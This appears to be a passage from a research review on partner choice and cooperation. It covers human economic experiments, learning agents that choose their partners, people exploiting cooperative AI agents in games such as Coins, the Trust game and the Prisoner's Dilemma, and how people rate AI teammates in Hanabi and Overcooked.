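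Choosing a partner can also change how the chooser behaves. Robert Slonim and Ellen Garbarino reported in 2008 that people showed more trust and altruism when they could select their partners. Similarly, people in the conversation study in the previous section gave more to partners they had chosen. Some of the cooperation that follows partner choice may therefore come from people treating the partners they chose well, rather than from fear of rejection.

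Fear of losing a partner is easier to see in the laboratory labour market described in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004). Seven firms and ten workers traded for 15 periods. A firm offered a payment and asked for an effort level between 1 and 10. The worker who accepted could then choose any effort level and still keep the payment. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 points, while full effort cost the worker 18 points and minimal effort cost nothing. A worker without a contract received 5 points. Everyone had a fixed identification number, so a firm could make a private offer to a worker it already knew.

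Most trades began with private offers. Firms ended relationships with workers who put in little effort, and in successful long-term relationships, workers put in high effort and firms paid generously. If all workers were selfish and everyone knew it, workers would have done the minimum in the last period whatever had happened before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier period.

The payoffs show why the threat worked. If a firm pays 59 points for full effort, each side earns 41. A worker who does the minimum instead gains 18 points once. If the firm then drops the worker, he or she earns 36 points less in each period without a contract than in the job, so a 50 per cent chance of one such period cancels the gain. The risk was serious because three of the ten workers had to be without a contract at any time.

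In a follow-up experiment, the researchers reversed the numbers so that ten firms competed for seven workers, and a worker who lost one job could easily find another. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, report that the market performed just as well. Their explanation is that firms can pay a trusted worker more than the worker would get from a stranger, so a worker who is dropped still loses pay. For the threat of being dropped to sustain cooperation, a partner's next-best option must be worse than the current relationship, though it can still be a good one.

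People in larger groups also cooperate more when they can change partners. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) placed people in networks of about 20, initially linking a fifth of all possible pairs. In each round, a player either gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or gave nothing. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average.

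In one condition, the links never changed. In two others, the researchers picked 10 or 30 per cent of all pairs after each round and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut the link, or create one if there was none. Cooperation declined when the links were fixed and when 10 per cent of pairs were picked, but held steady at 30 per cent.

The risk of losing existing links was probably not enough to deter defectors, even in the faster condition. Each neighbour had only a 15 per cent chance per round of being able to cut the link. If neighbours cooperated until they left, and left at the first opportunity, a link would be worth about 312 points to someone who always defected and 250 to someone who always cooperated. But players began with four times as many strangers as neighbours, so they had much to gain from attracting new links. Jordan, Rand and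 colleagues (2013) reanalysed these data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* and found that early updates created far more links than they broke. They suggest that people cooperated partly to attract new partners, even when their current neighbours were defecting.

Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people more control over their partnerships and changed the value of leaving a partner. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds. Players chose whom to approach or drop, and both sides had to agree to a new link. Allowing even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. When players could make changes more often, 80 to 100 per cent of them cooperated for most of the game, but cooperation collapsed near the end.

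Surprisingly, players rarely dropped defectors. Only 10 per cent of their changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of defectors' proposals. The payoffs explain this:

| Points per round from one link | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
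| Defector with a defector | 1 | −1 |
| No link | 0 | 0 |

Under the original payoffs, a cooperator who could make one change gained 4 points by adding another cooperator but only 1 by dropping a defector. So cooperators tolerated defectors, and eventually many began to defect too. Under the modified payoffs, dropping a defector saved 5 points. The share of deletions rose to 22 per cent, and in seven of nine games more than 90 per cent of players cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. This result is more convincing because the harsher payoffs could easily have frightened people into defecting first.

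These figures come from only 108 people, who each played about 21 of the 94 games on average. Wang and colleagues ran the conditions in random order and adjusted for experience, but newcomers might still need longer to reach such high levels of cooperation.

### Can partner choice explain fairness?

In the 2004 labour market, firms and workers tended to share the gains from trade equally, even though workers outnumbered jobs. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber proposed in 2013 that people's sense of fairness evolved through partner choice. Suppose any two people can produce 12 points together. Someone who offers a partner 4 will lose them to someone who offers 5, and competition will push the offer up to 6. Offering 7 is unnecessary because the partner would stay for 6. Someone who contributes more has better options elsewhere, so they can expect a larger share. In this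 theory, people who naturally want to share in proportion to contributions are good at keeping partners without giving too much away.

The argument depends on people having similar outside options, and critics object that they often don't. If one side is scarce, a market gives that side more, as it did for the wasps, which looks more like bargaining power than fairness. One reply is that roles change over a lifetime, so someone in demand today may be easy to replace tomorrow, and the differences average out. That may be true of hunting partners who take turns at each task, but it is less convincing where some people have lasting advantages. In such cases, partner choice can increase inequality because productive people pair up with each other, as Barclay also notes.

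The labour markets offer mixed evidence. Workers had much worse alternatives than firms in one market and much better ones in the other, yet they and the firms divided the gains in much the same way. People seem to bring a sense of fair shares to a market, but the outside options there can't have produced it. The evolutionary explanation therefore has to rely on conditions in the distant past, which are hard to check.

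Critics also point out that people share money with anonymous strangers who could never choose them. Baumard and colleagues answer that someone who is fair only when it pays will eventually misjudge the situation and get caught, so a sincere concern for fairness protects a reputation better than constant calculation. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then fit both selfish and selfless sharing. Another objection is that morality includes more than fair division. People condemn disloyalty and disrespect, for example, and it is unclear how much of this a theory about sharing gains can explain.

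### Agents that learn from being passed over

Learning agents allow a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what reward the agents are trained to maximize. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents whose only reward was their own points. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and updates that estimate after every experience.

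At the start of each round, every agent saw all the others' last moves and picked a partner. The pair then played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 points and the cooperator got 0. An agent therefore always scored 1 point less in that round by cooperating than by defecting. But an extra game with a cooperative partner added 3 points, so cooperating made up for this loss if it led to at least one such game for every three times the agent cooperated.

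With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With partner selection, they went through four phases:

1. They defected, since they had not yet learned whom to pick.
2. After about 2,500 episodes of training, they learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents learned tit for tat, so exploitation paid less.
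4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

Cooperation also depended on retaliation. An agent could not refuse to play with one that had picked it, so a defector that nobody wanted could still choose a victim every round. Agents playing tit for tat made this unprofitable by defecting in return. Retaliating put them at a disadvantage, because other agents saw only their last move and could not tell a punisher from a cheat. For part of the training, agents that always cooperated earned more than the retaliators they depended on for protection.

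The result also depended on how often the agents tried random actions. Agents that did this too rarely never reached the cooperative phase, even with twice as much training. Those that did it too often moved through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) used the same payoffs but gave 30 agents less information about each other. Each agent remembered only what every other agent had last done to it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent of games when only the agent that had chosen its partner learned from the encounter whether to pick that partner again. It rose above 40 per cent when both partners learned from each encounter, but exploitation remained the most common outcome.

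The researchers then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. With this small change, over 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation.

Leung and colleagues traced the difference to the network of partners. Agents without observers picked only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, because they knew little about anyone else. If a familiar partner switched to defection, they had no good alternative. Agents with observers picked an average of 4.26 different partners. Those that played tit for tat also attracted more partners, which helped their strategy spread. The agents' choice of partners affected what they learned, which in turn affected their later choices.

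Cooperation was weaker in larger groups, where one observer sees a smaller share of what happens. With 50 agents, it fell to about 85 per cent, and adding a second observer raised it back above 90 per cent. High learning or exploration rates kept cooperation below 80 per cent. At these rates, more agents cooperated unconditionally, which left the population less able to resist defectors.

All these agents chose between two moves in a small game and could change partners without penalty. Agents moving around a grid might not learn the same behavior, since they would have to work out from a long series of steps why others had stopped picking them. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), partners stay together for at least ten rounds, which is a little closer to a lasting relationship, but a selected agent cannot refuse there either.

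### What the choice in Coins lacked

The third Coins experiment met some of the conditions for partner choice. The agents differed clearly in how they treated people, and participants could see this and leave. Participants had only their own experience to go on. That was not enough for Leung and colleagues' agents, but experience was more reliable in Coins because the agents there never changed their strategy.

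However, participants could not choose between agents, so the agents did not compete with each other. The estimate in the previous section suggests that playing alone paid more than playing with even a considerate agent. If so, a participant who cared only about money would refuse every agent, and an agent would gain nothing by being considerate.

The agents also did not learn from refusals, because their training was already over. The experiment therefore measured a preference that could put pressure on agents to be considerate, but it did not apply that pressure. To apply it, developers would have to train agents on people's refusals or keep only the agents that people return to.

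## Do people choose generous agents in order to exploit them?

The prosocial agents in Coins leave a participant's coins alone even while the participant is taking theirs. A participant might want to play with such an agent again because it is generous or because it is easy to exploit. In experiments in the United States, many people took advantage of cooperative machines. But people can exploit a machine without having chosen it for that purpose, and the payoffs in the third Coins experiment make exploitation an unlikely motive for most people who asked for a second game.

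### What robbery pays

Suppose a participant and a prosocial agent pick up 14 coins, seven of each colour, under the original payoffs, and the agent never takes the participant's coins. Each coin the participant takes from the agent earns the participant 1 point and leaves the agent 3 points worse off.

| Coins the participant takes from the agent | Participant's points | Agent's points | Participant's bonus in Study 1 |
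|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 70 cents |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | $1.00 |
| 7 | 14 | −14 | $1.40 |

Few people would manage to take all seven of the agent's coins, since the agent is heading for them too. But the agent won't take the participant's coins, so a participant who wants to exploit it can go for its coins first and collect their own afterward.

With a selfish agent, the same participant would finish on about 0 points if both grabbed equally. Considerate and exploitative participants both earn more with a prosocial agent, so both have a reason to prefer it. This makes the link between score and preference hard to interpret, because a high score can come from the agent's restraint or from the participant exploiting the agent. Perceived warmth doesn't solve the problem, since an exploitative participant may also rate the agent as warm and want to exploit it again.

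The statistical models that McKee and colleagues published include the participant's total score but not how many of the agent's coins the participant took. The game records should contain that number. If participants who took many of the agent's coins were keener to play with the prosocial agents again than those who took few, that would suggest exploitation.

One result already counts mildly against it. The prosocial agent that made random moves should have been the easier one to beat to a coin, yet people showed no clear preference for it over the skilled prosocial agent. (It also took some of their coins by mistake, which may have cancelled out the attraction.)

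The third experiment provides a better argument against exploitation as a motive. Under its shifted payoffs, a participant got 3 points for taking one of the agent's coins and 2 points if the agent collected it, so taking the coin added only 1 point, worth 2 cents. Taking all seven of the agent's coins would have raised the participant's score from 35 to 42, or by 14 cents. But by the earlier estimate, a participant who wanted every coin could also have earned 42 points by collecting the same 14 coins alone, without having to race anyone for them.

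The agent could raise such a person's earnings only by collecting coins that they would have missed, which makes it useful as a helper. Some people may have enjoyed exploiting the agent for its own sake, or not worked out how much they would earn by playing alone. In the first two experiments, participants compared agents only with each other, so an agent that was easy to exploit was one of the most profitable options.

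### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested two explanations for why people cooperate less with machines than with other people. People may be protecting themselves from machines they expect to be selfish, or taking advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. In nine online experiments, 1,975 participants in the United States each played one game once, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so it was no more generous than a typical human partner.

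In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The researchers also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The table shows how many participants expected their partner to cooperate and how many cooperated themselves.

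| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People trusted the AI about as much as they trusted a person, but as second players they were less than half as likely to reciprocate with the AI as with a person. Taking everything earned them an extra 30 points, or 60 cents.

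The Stag Hunt game tested whether people just wanted to beat the AI. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points and left the other with nothing, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. Participants cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with people, and the difference was not significant. They apparently wanted more money for themselves and had little interest in beating the AI if it meant earning less.

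The first player in the Trust game may have trusted the second for selfish reasons, so Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the partner's kindness was unmistakable. In this Reciprocity game, the participant moves first and last. In between, the partner can take a safe payoff or give the participant the final decision, which puts the partner at risk without any chance of earning more. The participant then chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves with nothing for the partner. Among participants who reached this decision, 43 per cent shared with a human partner and 22 per cent with the AI. Those who took everything also felt less guilty if their partner was the AI rather than a person.

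The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken is much weaker than the evidence from Trust. For the first two games, the researchers used one-sided tests, which assume in advance that any difference will favour humans. Two-sided tests would put both p-values just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The Trust result comes from people who knew that their partner had already cooperated, which is closer to the situation in Coins, where participants can watch an agent pass by their coins.

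A review of more than 90 experiments, cited in *The art of compensation*, also found that people behave more selfishly towards computerised players and try to exploit them.

However, participants in the Karpus experiments could not choose their partner, so the results show how people treat a cooperative machine but not whether they would seek one out. The experiments also did not include a machine that cooperates unconditionally. In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, LMU's announcement of the study, senior author Ophelia Deroy predicts that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will be "cooperative no matter what". This is a reasonable extrapolation, and the prosocial agents in Coins are closer to that description than the AI in the experiments was.

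### The United States and Japan

The tendency to exploit machines varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with earlier data from 604 people in the United States.

| Cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI | US, with a human | US, with AI |
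|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese participants also felt guiltier about exploiting the AI, rating their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Japanese participants felt about as guilty about exploiting a person as the AI, while Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person, at 1.5.

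The data are too weak to support the claim in the paper's abstract that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. Across both games, among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61 per cent cooperated with AI and 69 per cent with humans. This difference was not significant, but the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. There is better evidence that the effect is smaller in Japan, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

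The American data for these two games also date from 2019, and the Japanese data from 2021, during the pandemic. The timing could explain some of the difference, although Americans still exploited AI in a repeat of the Trust game in 2020.

### Guilt, and a partner that hits back

Nationality cannot explain why the Coins participants sounded more remorseful, since they lived in the United States too. Several wrote that they felt bad about taking coins from the prosocial agents, which McKee and colleagues note conflicts with the view that people are keen to exploit AI. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because one of these participants admitted to stealing coins because it was easy, so guilt did not always stop people from taking coins. The comments are also only a few examples, whereas Karpus and colleagues asked every participant to rate their guilt.

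A laboratory study, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), seems to contradict the exploitation results more directly. In it, 234 people in Britain played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Most played with a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-5.2, and knew it was an AI. Each participant played seven games, and after every round the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each, mutual defection paid 17 each, and a lone defector got 37 while the cooperator got nothing.

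Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent when they could chat with the AI before each game, and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. That was about 8 points higher than among people who chatted with a human partner, though the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best described the participants' choices:

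| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 9% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | 40% | 12% | 28% |

(Two less common strategies make up the rest.)

People who could talk to the AI seemed to cooperate with it unconditionally, while they tended to reciprocate with a human. But if neither player ever defects, someone who always cooperates makes the same choices as someone who plays tit for tat. With chat in every round, only 16 per cent of rounds against the AI came after a defection, so the method had little data to distinguish the two strategies. The difference in unconditional cooperation between AI and human partners was also just short of statistical significance.

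More importantly, this AI was not easy to rob. Its play most resembled tit for tat, and when people defected in the games without chat, it usually punished them for several rounds. A game lasts five rounds on average, so the payoffs give these expected totals:

| Participant's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 150 |
| Always defect | 185 | 105 |

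Someone who cares only about points should exploit a partner that always cooperates, but should always cooperate with one that plays tit for tat. Steady cooperation with this AI could therefore come from self-interest as easily as from kindness. The study shows that people can cooperate well with a machine that retaliates, but it gives little evidence of how they would treat one that doesn't.

### Why the studies disagree

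Communication is one clear difference. Without chat, the participants in Britain behaved more like those in the American experiments. Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of their games with the AI, and the human defected first in nearly all of those. Many of these people were losing money, since always defecting earned less than cooperating. They may not have realised that the AI would both cooperate and retaliate. In the chats, when the AI stated a rule for the repeated game, it almost always told participants that it would return cooperation and punish defection.

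The size of the chat effect is uncertain. Anwar and Georgalos ran the games with chat in Lancaster and most likely drew on similar students in Birmingham for the games without it, but the groups may still have differed. The games between humans also took place in Birmingham, with 40 seconds of chat instead of 120. No human pairs played without chat, so the study cannot show whether people who can't talk treat an AI worse than a person.

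Repetition discourages exploitation only if the partner responds to what happened before. In the American experiments, the game ended after one decision by each side, or a few in the Reciprocity game, so nobody could punish a defector afterwards. A Coins game includes many chances to take a coin, but the agents never retaliated, so repetition gave participants more time to discover that the agent would not change and no reason to hold back.

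The studies also differ in who loses when people exploit the agent. In most of the American experiments, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. In one variation, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But an institution may be too remote for people to feel much sympathy for it. The later paper by Karpus and colleagues cites experiments in which people shared more with a computer if its payoff determined what another person earned.

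Taking coins from an agent in Coins harmed no person either, which makes the guilt participants felt more striking. They had watched a figure on the screen lose coins to them for a minute, which may feel more like mistreating someone than choosing between two symbols does. Outside the laboratory, most machines that people might exploit act on someone's behalf. For example, a driver who cuts off a considerate self-driving car delays its passengers. Experiments in which an agent's points belong to no one may therefore overstate how readily people would exploit such machines.

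### Tit for tat with coins

An agent can be considerate without being easy to exploit if it cooperates conditionally, based on how its partner behaves. This is harder in Coins than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who steps left might be about to take the other player's coin or might be taking the shortest route to their own. The current state of the room also doesn't show who took which coins earlier, so the agent needs some record of the past.

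Lerer and Peysakhovich built such an agent from the cooperative and selfish policies they had already trained. The agent switches between them during the game:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by its partner, it estimates how many points the partner can expect from now on, and how many the partner could have expected after making the cooperative move instead. The difference is a debit.
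3. It adds the debits together and keeps cooperating as long as the total stays below a threshold.
4. If the total passes the threshold, it plays selfishly for *k* steps and then returns to cooperation.

In symbols, the debit for a partner's action *a* in state *s* is

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C),

where a_C is the cooperative action. Q is the total reward that the partner can expect after the action if both players cooperate from then on. The agent chooses *k* so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times the debit, with α greater than 1.

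As a rough example with the original payoffs, a participant in the 14-coin game above earns 7 points in 300 steps if both players are considerate and about 0 if both are selfish. The participant therefore loses about 1 point for every 43 steps in which both are selfish. If the participant steals one coin for a gain of 1 point, and α is 2, the agent has to be selfish for about 86 steps, or 17 seconds, so that the participant loses 2 points. A participant who stole in the last few seconds would still come out ahead, because the game would end before the punishment did.

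Counting points instead of judging individual moves makes the agent more tolerant. A partner who takes an unusual but equally cooperative route builds up no debit. The threshold allows for small errors in the agent's estimates, and could also allow for a person who steps on the wrong coin by accident. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if the estimates are exact and cooperation is valuable enough, the partner earns most by cooperating whenever the agent does.

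The designer still has to decide what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined it as maximizing the total score, but they note that people also care about how the points are divided. Under the shifted payoffs, maximizing the total requires an agent to take coins that their owner cannot reach, which the owner might well see as theft.

### A learning algorithm with something to say

Their tournament pitted trained agents against each other, so it cannot show how people would respond to this kind of retaliation. A 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos cite as a precedent for their own, comes closer. Its algorithm learned during a repeated game which of several strategies, including some meant to deter exploitation, worked best with its current partner. The algorithm could also send messages from a fixed list, such as a proposal to cooperate, and it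 adjusted its choice of strategy in response to its partner's messages.

Across three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. Without messages, people rarely established lasting cooperation with the algorithm or with each other. Messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair, and the algorithm did about as well with people as people did with each other. Two copies of the algorithm playing together did better than either kind of pair. The algorithm seldom broke cooperation once it began, and it usually did what it had said it would do. Many people, however, broke their promises or defected after several good rounds.

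The participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and many could not tell, so the result doesn't show that people will cooperate as readily with a machine they recognise. The chatbot study partly addresses this, since its participants knew they were playing with an AI and still cooperated in most rounds when they could talk to it.

### Would an agent that retaliates still seem warm?

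Nobody appears to have had people play Coins with a retaliating agent and rate its warmth, so the evidence is indirect. Research on how people judge others has found that a single mean act can undo an impression of kindness, and an agent that grabs coins for 17 seconds might look mean. Participants may not connect the punishment with their own earlier thefts, especially if it began only after several small ones had added up. But people consider intentions when they judge an unfair offer, so they might forgive retaliation if they understood the reason for it.

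The answer should also depend on the participant. Someone who leaves the agent's coins alone would never trigger the punishment, and would see much the same behaviour as from the prosocial agents in the original experiments, while someone who takes them would see the agent turn selfish. The same agent could therefore get high warmth ratings from considerate people and low ones from people who take its coins. If both groups could choose their partners, the considerate people would tend to stay with the agent and the others would tend to leave.

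A retaliating agent might protect its reputation by sending messages that explain what provoked it. The chatbot announced that it would retaliate and did so, yet it still had good relationships with most of the people who could talk to it. But Anwar and Georgalos measured cooperation, and their participants could not choose another partner or leave. People might cooperate with a retaliator because they like it, or just because they understand that defecting would not benefit them.

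An experiment could have participants play a game with each of two prosocial agents, one that retaliates and one that never does, and then choose between them. If participants who stole coins preferred the agent that never retaliates, that would be evidence of exploitation, particularly if the preference grew with the number of coins they had stolen. Participants who did not steal should be close to indifferent, because both agents would have treated them alike.

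## Does the preference for warmth hold in other games and with other machines?

People favour warm machines most consistently when they have reason to wonder whose interests the machines serve. When a person and a machine share a goal, ability tends to matter more. Even then, a team's score can be a poor predictor of which partner people like.

### Partners that want the same thing

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses up a hint to tell the other player which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The two players build five piles in ascending order and share a score of up to 25 points.

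In 2021, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners. One followed rules written by a programmer, while the other had learned the game through a method designed to help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Team scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. They found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well, according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*

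Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the learned agent, and all three strongly preferred the other one. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with the rule-based one. (Participants received the same gift card whatever they scored, apart from a $50 prize for the best player, so they had little reason to choose by score.)

Skill may still have mattered to participants, who also said that the rule-based agent was the better Hanabi player. Their preference matched their view of the agents' ability, but not the score.

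The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much more harshly than the ten novices did, and the novices rated the two agents about equally. Experienced players probably expect a hint to have a familiar meaning. The learned agent sometimes ignored hints, and some agents trained in the same way use private codes, such as naming a colour to signal that they will discard their fifth card.

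In their later, larger Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues tested eight AI partners and paid people an extra dollar for each point of their average score. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated how well they had worked together. This time, some learned agents were among the highest rated. The simplest of these used only information in the game, not conventions shared with other agents. So people had not disliked the earlier agent merely because it had learned the game by itself.

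Among the seven agents left after excluding one that moved at random, the teamwork rating correlated at 0.20 with the team's score and at 0.30 with the variety of the agent's actions. That difference is too small to show that people want variety, especially since an irrelevant property can easily correlate with the ratings of so few agents. Siu and colleagues also point out that people might want a highly repetitive partner for a job such as manufacturing.

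Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The researchers also estimate that a 1-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards cards it knows are playable goes with a 9-point drop on the 35-point teamwork scale. But in games between AI agents, only the random agent made this mistake more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, so a 1-point increase is larger than any difference among the other agents. It seems clearer that people notice obvious blunders. They may forgive them less easily than research on judging other people would suggest, because in Hanabi a partner's blunder hurts both players.

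Score and preference agreed better in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and receive equal rewards for each soup they deliver. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, had 114 people play 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. After every two games, participants said which partner they had preferred, as in the first two Coins studies. The main comparison involved four training methods:

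- **Self-play**: the agent trained with copies of itself, as the Coins agents did.
- **Population play**: 32 agents trained with one another.
- **Behavioural cloning play**: the agent trained with a model that imitated recordings of people.
- **Fictitious co-play**: the agent trained with 32 other agents, including untrained and half-trained versions of each. These partners did not change, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

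The agent trained by fictitious co-play delivered the most soup with people, and people preferred it to all the others. Teams with the population-play agent and the behavioural-cloning agent delivered similar amounts, but people preferred the behavioural-cloning agent, which had trained with a model of a human.

### A partner that pays attention

The Hanabi and Overcooked studies did not measure perceived warmth, and the agents had no reason to work against anyone. People seem to have wanted a partner that responded to them and whose moves they could understand. One Overcooked participant noticed that some partners stepped around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

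The agents' behaviour supports this. The fictitious co-play agent spent 35 per cent of its time moving, more than any other agent, which suggests that it got into fewer standoffs. In kitchens with two cooking pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

People may find it hard to tell an unresponsive partner from an uncaring one. If a Hanabi player hints that a card is valuable and the partner discards it, the partner may have misunderstood or may not care, but either way it has ignored what the player was trying to do. In Coins, an agent that leaves a person's coins alone gives the opposite impression. The difficulty of telling unresponsive and uncaring partners apart may explain why similar complaints arise in games with and without a conflict of interest, though nobody has tested this by asking Hanabi or Overcooked players to rate warmth.

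An agent can also obstruct someone while pursuing the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen in which onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, but a person who dislikes onions may want to cook with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent whose training partners made only onion soup spoils that person's plan. The paper proposes adding training partners with unusual preferences, even ones that lower the score.

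Predictability matters in mixed-motive games too. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. The first to cross earns 50 bonus points. Players lose points for changing speed, and both lose heavily if they collide. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people. In the best encounters, it became clear early who would go first.

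Yang and colleagues also estimated each player's SVO from moment to moment. In the most successful encounters, the two players' angles quickly added up to about 90°, meaning that one claimed priority and the other gave way. Two considerate players who both hold back coordinate badly. An AI model that incorporated these principles earned nearly four times the total score of a baseline strategy when it played with people, and 43 per cent more than pairs of people did. These results concern scores rather than preferences, but they show that a considerate partner also has to make its intentions clear.

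### Machines whose loyalty is in doubt

McKee, Bai and Fiske's *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 people. Participants saw an AI system as warmer when they thought its interests matched their own, and as more competent when it seemed to act independently.

Telling people about a system's goals had only a small effect on how closely they thought its interests matched theirs. In one study, 901 participants read about imaginary systems. Some systems were rewarded for helping people with their goals, while others pursued different goals. On a five-point scale, participants rated the match at 3.31 for the systems rewarded for helping and 3.15 for the others.

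The last of the nine studies let 1,040 people play with trained agents for money. In each of two rounds, both players received 10 tokens and could give any number of them to the other, who received five times as many. A player who gave away *c* tokens and whose partner gave away *d* therefore finished the round with

10 − c + 5d.

If both gave everything, each got 50, and if neither gave anything, each kept 10. If only one gave everything, the giver got nothing and the other got 60. The agents had low, moderate or high SVO settings, and half the participants had to press a button before their agent would act.

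Early in the game, participants rated the three kinds of agent at 2.26, 2.80 and 3.08 for warmth, in order of increasing SVO. SVO accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in these early ratings and about 31 per cent of the variation in ratings after two rounds. Participants apparently learned much more from watching an agent behave than from its initial description. Agents that acted without a prompt seemed slightly more competent, at 3.68 compared with 3.36.

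People gave more to agents that seemed warmer. In the first round, the odds ratio was 1.16 for warmth and 1.02 for competence, and only the effect of warmth was significant. That effect was small. Someone who would otherwise give 5 tokens would give about 5.4 to an agent that seemed one unit warmer. In the second round, the odds ratios were 1.39 for warmth and 1.13 for competence, and both effects were significant. But participants rated the agents the second time after making their choices and seeing how the game went, so we can't conclude from the second-round figures that impressions caused the giving.

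Participants in this study decided how to treat an assigned partner. In *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) instead asked people to choose between two AI systems. Technion's *Winning Warmth in AI Systems* reports that more than 1,600 people took part in total and that, for systems without a face or voice, the researchers defined warmth by whom the system mainly benefits.

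In one example, people chose between two systems that recommend car insurance. The first used data from 1,000 insurance plans, and its developers had built it to help people like the participant. The second used a state-of-the-art neural network and data from a million plans, but its purpose was to help insurance agents make better offers. Most people chose the first.

This was a sensible choice even for someone who cared only about money, because a clever system that works for the seller may be good at getting buyers to pay too much. Participants may also have discounted the difference in ability, since 1,000 plans is already more than most people would ever compare. The experiment shows that people care whom a system works for, but it does not show that they would accept worse advice for the sake of kindness. The participants also chose between descriptions, without using either system.

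Samson and Zaleśkiewicz used similar descriptions in their trust game, but participants had money at stake. Participants could send up to 10 tokens, worth one penny each, and the researchers tripled whatever they sent. The researchers described the other player, human or AI, as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself, and rated its skill at the game as either 1 or 10 out of 10.

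| Tokens sent to | Warm player | Cold player |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 |
| AI | 6.32 | 3.47 |

The researchers had expected competence to matter more than warmth for AI players, but warmth mattered more. Across human and AI players, the highly skilled received only 0.67 tokens more than the unskilled.

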